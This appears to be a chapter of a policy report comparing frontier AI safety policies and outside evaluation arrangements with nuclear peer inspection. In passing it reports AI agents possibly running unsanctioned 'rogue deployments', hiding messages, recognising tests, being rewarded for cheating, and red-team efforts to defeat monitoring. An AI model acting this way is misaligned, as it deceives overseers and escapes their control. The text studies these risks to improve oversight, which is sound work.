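AI developers' safety policies are the nearest thing they have to written standards. In these policies, each company sets out when a model would be too dangerous to develop or release without more protection. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025 for nine elements. All twelve include safeguards for released models, some form of oversight and a procedure for updates, and eleven include measures against model theft. Only six, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, contain all nine elements.

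Amazon and xAI gave conditions for holding back a release but none for stopping development. This gap matters because the attack on Hugging Face began in a test of models that OpenAI was still developing. The policies also differ in the risks they cover. Most cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, and many cover AI that automates AI research. Google DeepMind's also covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's did not list it as a separate threat. Cohere's concentrates on harms such as malware and discrimination.

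Even when two companies fear the same harm, they set different thresholds for it. The table summarises the wording that METR collected on biological weapons, some of which also covers other weapons.

| Developer | Whom the model would have to help | What help would cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significant help to make or obtain a weapon and use it |
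| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant background | Meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Groups with low to medium resources | Enough help to add severe expected harm, compared with having no generative AI |
| Microsoft | Experts, or people with moderate skill | Meaningful help to experts with a new threat, or to the moderately skilled with a known one |

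Whether a model exceeds a risk threshold can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose a novice would succeed 1 per cent of the time with the tools of 2021, 6 per cent with the AI already on sale, and 8 per cent with a new model. The new model adds 7 percentage points compared with the 2021 tools, but only 2 compared with the AI already on sale. Two careful inspectors could therefore disagree about whether the same model exceeded the threshold.

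The policies also change quickly. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, both adopted since its February report. In the two years between INPO's visits, a reactor changes little, but an AI developer may replace its best model several times.

Law is making developers' safety policies more alike in form. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework that defines their thresholds, and signatories to the European Union's code of practice are expected to set measurable levels of risk. Each company still sets most of its own thresholds. A body such as SAFA could agree on common ones, which would be easier than agreeing on how to build the models.

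### Different policies, similar training

Differences between developers make it harder for them to judge one another's safety practices, but they also affect how much an accident at one hurts the others. A developer that can show it works differently has a good answer for customers who ask whether it could have the same accident.

Developers' training methods seem to differ less than their policies. This similarity makes shared failures, such as accidentally rewarding models for cheating, more likely, but it also makes one developer's engineers better judges of another's work. Anthropic's staff had to repair faulty training tasks in the spring of 2026, so they would know what to look for in OpenAI's.

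Better inspection could weaken developers' reasons to police one another. In the four-firm example, each of the other firms lost 30 through spillover from an accident and gained 10 in new business. Suppose inspectors confirm that one of them doesn't have the fault that caused the accident, and customers believe the inspectors. If that firm's spillover loss falls to 5, it gains 5 overall. It then has no financial reason to prevent similar accidents elsewhere, while a firm that shares the fault still loses 20 overall. INPO largely avoids this problem by keeping its grades from the public, so utilities still depend on a shared reputation even though their chief executives know which ones are doing badly.

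Without inspection, on the other hand, every developer can claim to be different after an accident and nobody can check.

### What outsiders can see

Anyone can read a developer's safety policy and test the models it sells, but outsiders can't normally see the tasks a company trains its models on, how its staff watch models in use inside the company, or what an unreleased model can do. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information and products. An outsider who has only a company's published test results can't tell whether the company softened or left out the bad ones.

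Testing a finished model shortly before release misses a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, adds that safety also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use its models, and that models may recognise a test and behave better than usual.

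Some of this secrecy is justified on safety grounds, since criminals could use details of a company's safeguards to get round them, but much of it is commercial. A nuclear utility loses little if a visitor learns how it tests its pumps, while a developer's training methods are a large part of its advantage over competitors. An engineer from OpenAI could hardly check whether Anthropic's training rewards cheating without learning how Anthropic trains its models.

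Even when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they kept to those already on sale. They have shown outsiders far more.

### One evaluator at four rivals

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and gave it private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could have made these deployments able to withstand a serious attempt to stop them.

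METR thus had inside access to four competitors without any of them gaining access to the others. It could also look for similar weaknesses at different companies. METR says one of its employees spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents. In October it described a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research. Both exercises uncovered new weaknesses.

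The companies kept considerable control over the spring exercise. Each could withdraw without the public finding out until it approved the use of its private information, and each could remove or disguise information about itself. METR acknowledged that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main findings. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, partly because its work depends on good relations with them.

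METR gave each company a private report, and no company had to explain a bad report to its competitors. INPO also discourages public comparisons, but its president reads every utility's grade to the other chief executives.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's assessments of its own risks several times, not always favourably. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report from February did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models, and METR thought the survey was too small and badly framed to provide much evidence about the overall risk.

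In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that misaligned models posed little risk of catastrophe as of July. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and described their work as fairly lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

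Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

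Jurkovic and colleagues published their conclusion three months after the date it concerned, and by then METR had evaluated a newer Claude model. They thought the main protection was that the July models weren't very capable, so their conclusion could become out of date as soon as Anthropic had a more capable model.

METR had much more access for its next investigation, into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from August to October, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave them free use of its models but no payment. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if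 the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The public can't check most of the reasoning behind this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic also removed METR's analysis of the obstacles that might slow progress. Whether such obstacles exist was one of the most important questions in the investigation, because without them AI could improve faster and faster.

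METR was allowed to state that Anthropic had redacted important evidence, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even with full access, researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained unsure how to put it together.

METR's access let it check Anthropic's public statements against its private ones. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's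 Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A competitor's engineer might have spotted the same discrepancy, but Anthropic would not have shown a competitor the figures. It removed whatever might help other developers, even from a report by an organisation it trusted.

### Auditors and levels of assurance

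Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine AI developers much as accountants examine companies' finances, by looking at private information and publishing a conclusion that others can rely on. The audits would cover the whole company, including its security and how it makes decisions, because a model can do harm without going on sale.

A January 2026 paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit deserves. AAL-1 corresponds to the best practice at the time, and the paper recommends it as a minimum for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors would see more private information, rely less on what the company told them, and consider risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 would require auditors to take still less on trust, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect their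 conclusions. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at either level.

METR's autumn investigation at Anthropic went well beyond testing a finished model, so its access resembled that of AAL-2. Its scope was narrower than AAL-2's because METR mainly examined the pace of research.

Rapid change is a problem for auditors too. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit could become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to lapse automatically when an assumption behind it stops being true, and they want automated monitoring between full audits. For example, if an auditor approved a company's safeguards on the assumption that its agents had no internet access, the approval would end as soon as someone gave them access.

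They also worry that companies will shop around for lenient auditors. To prevent this, they want auditors to work on standard terms of engagement. To keep the quality of audits high, they also propose a non-profit body that would audit the auditors, be able to withdraw their accreditation, and use standards the government had approved. SAFA plans to certify auditors too, but its founders are companies that those auditors would examine. (The paper's own authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who could expect more work if governments and companies took its advice.)

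### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

When Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators in September, he compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it had, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. He also questioned METR's independence, because some of its employees are close friends of people at AI companies and it works in a building that some of them also use. He thinks accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

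METR later criticized Anthropic, which is evidence against the worry that friendship would keep it quiet. It also has its own money, and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. But it still cannot make Anthropic do anything, so Gyges's objection about authority still applies.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. This is a real improvement on the terms of the October review, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access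 to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require the team to redact some sensitive findings.

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee level" access too. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as participants in a pilot. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards success. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect faults such as deception, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mostly to help OpenAI's researchers.

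Six people from Apollo Research will work at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes their access as "scoped", meaning that OpenAI and Apollo have agreed on what they may see. The six will examine whether training encourages models to undermine their developer's control, and whether OpenAI would notice if they did.

Critics thought OpenAI had promised more than the pilot provides. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes it as much more restrictive than the access Altman had offered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but thinks the pilot falls short of the pledge. He quotes Apollo's account of the terms, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from a report, but not merely because a finding is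 unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell the public that it refused.

An inspector might learn from staff about a lapse like OpenAI's failure to understand its agents' messages before the attack on Hugging Face. Under the rule about employees, the inspector would need the developer's confirmation or other evidence before reporting it.

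The table compares what inspectors can see under each arrangement, and what they can publish.

| Inspection | Who inspects, and for how long | What they can see | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO's visits in 2011 | About 20 people, a third of them permanent staff and the rest from the industry, with two weeks on site | Crews at work, equipment and records | Grades go to the utilities' chief executives, not the public |
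| METR's spring pilot at four developers | METR staff, over about a month | Internal models, their reasoning, and how companies use and monitor them | A company could withdraw silently or redact its own information |
| METR's autumn investigation at Anthropic | About two and a half full-time staff, for eleven weeks | Data on training, computing power and internal models, with about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact, but METR could disclose that it had |
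| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, for four months | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | OpenAI may redact confidential evidence and must confirm some staff remarks |
| AAL-2 audit, as Brundage and colleagues propose | Independent auditors, with no fixed length | More private information than today, across the whole company | A public summary, with the full report for the board and sometimes regulators |

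Not all of the AI inspections are smaller than INPO's. An INPO team of twenty people does about 40 person-weeks of work in two weeks at a nuclear plant. METR's autumn investigation took about 28 person-weeks, and Apollo's will take about 100. But Apollo has to answer four questions about a company that is constantly changing its models, while an INPO team inspects one plant.

### Whether outsiders can replace peers

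Companies will show more to outside inspectors than to competitors, and outsiders have less reason to distort what they find. An engineer from Google might exaggerate a fault at OpenAI to win OpenAI's customers, or overlook it in the hope that OpenAI would later do the same for Google. Nuclear utilities could lend one another inspectors with less fear of this, because few competed and all stood to lose if an inspector missed something serious.

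Peers usually know more about the work than outsiders do. An INPO inspector on loan from another plant has recently done the job he is watching, and he takes useful ideas back to his own plant. Outside AI evaluators can fall behind on practices that companies keep secret. Mowshowitz observes that METR's team had not expected Anthropic's research to have sped up so much. The team learned how much it had by working inside the company, which is a good argument for long stays. Evaluators who move between companies can also pass on general lessons, such as a warning that agents may hide messages, without revealing how any company trains its models.

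EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Repeatable tests would help supply the common measure that AI lacks. One team could try to defeat every developer's monitoring in the same way and report how many attempts each company caught. The team would need new attacks regularly, because companies would learn to catch the old ones.

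Outsiders have a harder time supplying the pressure that makes INPO's grades matter. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. A utility executive with a bad grade has to face people who understand the problem and could suffer from it. The public can embarrass an AI developer, but it sees a redacted report and cannot easily tell a serious weakness from a minor one.

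Outside evaluators could inspect each developer and grade it on a common scale from 1 to 5, and the chief executives could then hear one another's grades in private. The grade would reveal nothing about how a company trains its models. Competitors would not need to see the evidence behind it, but they would have to trust the evaluators, as the public already has to when a report is heavily redacted.

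Confidentiality is the weak point of peer review among AI developers. A utility gained little by telling newspapers that a distant plant had received a 4, but an AI developer could use a competitor's bad grade to win customers and recruit its staff. With only five or six companies taking part, there would be few suspects if a grade leaked. That might deter some executives, but others might risk suspicion to win a large contract.
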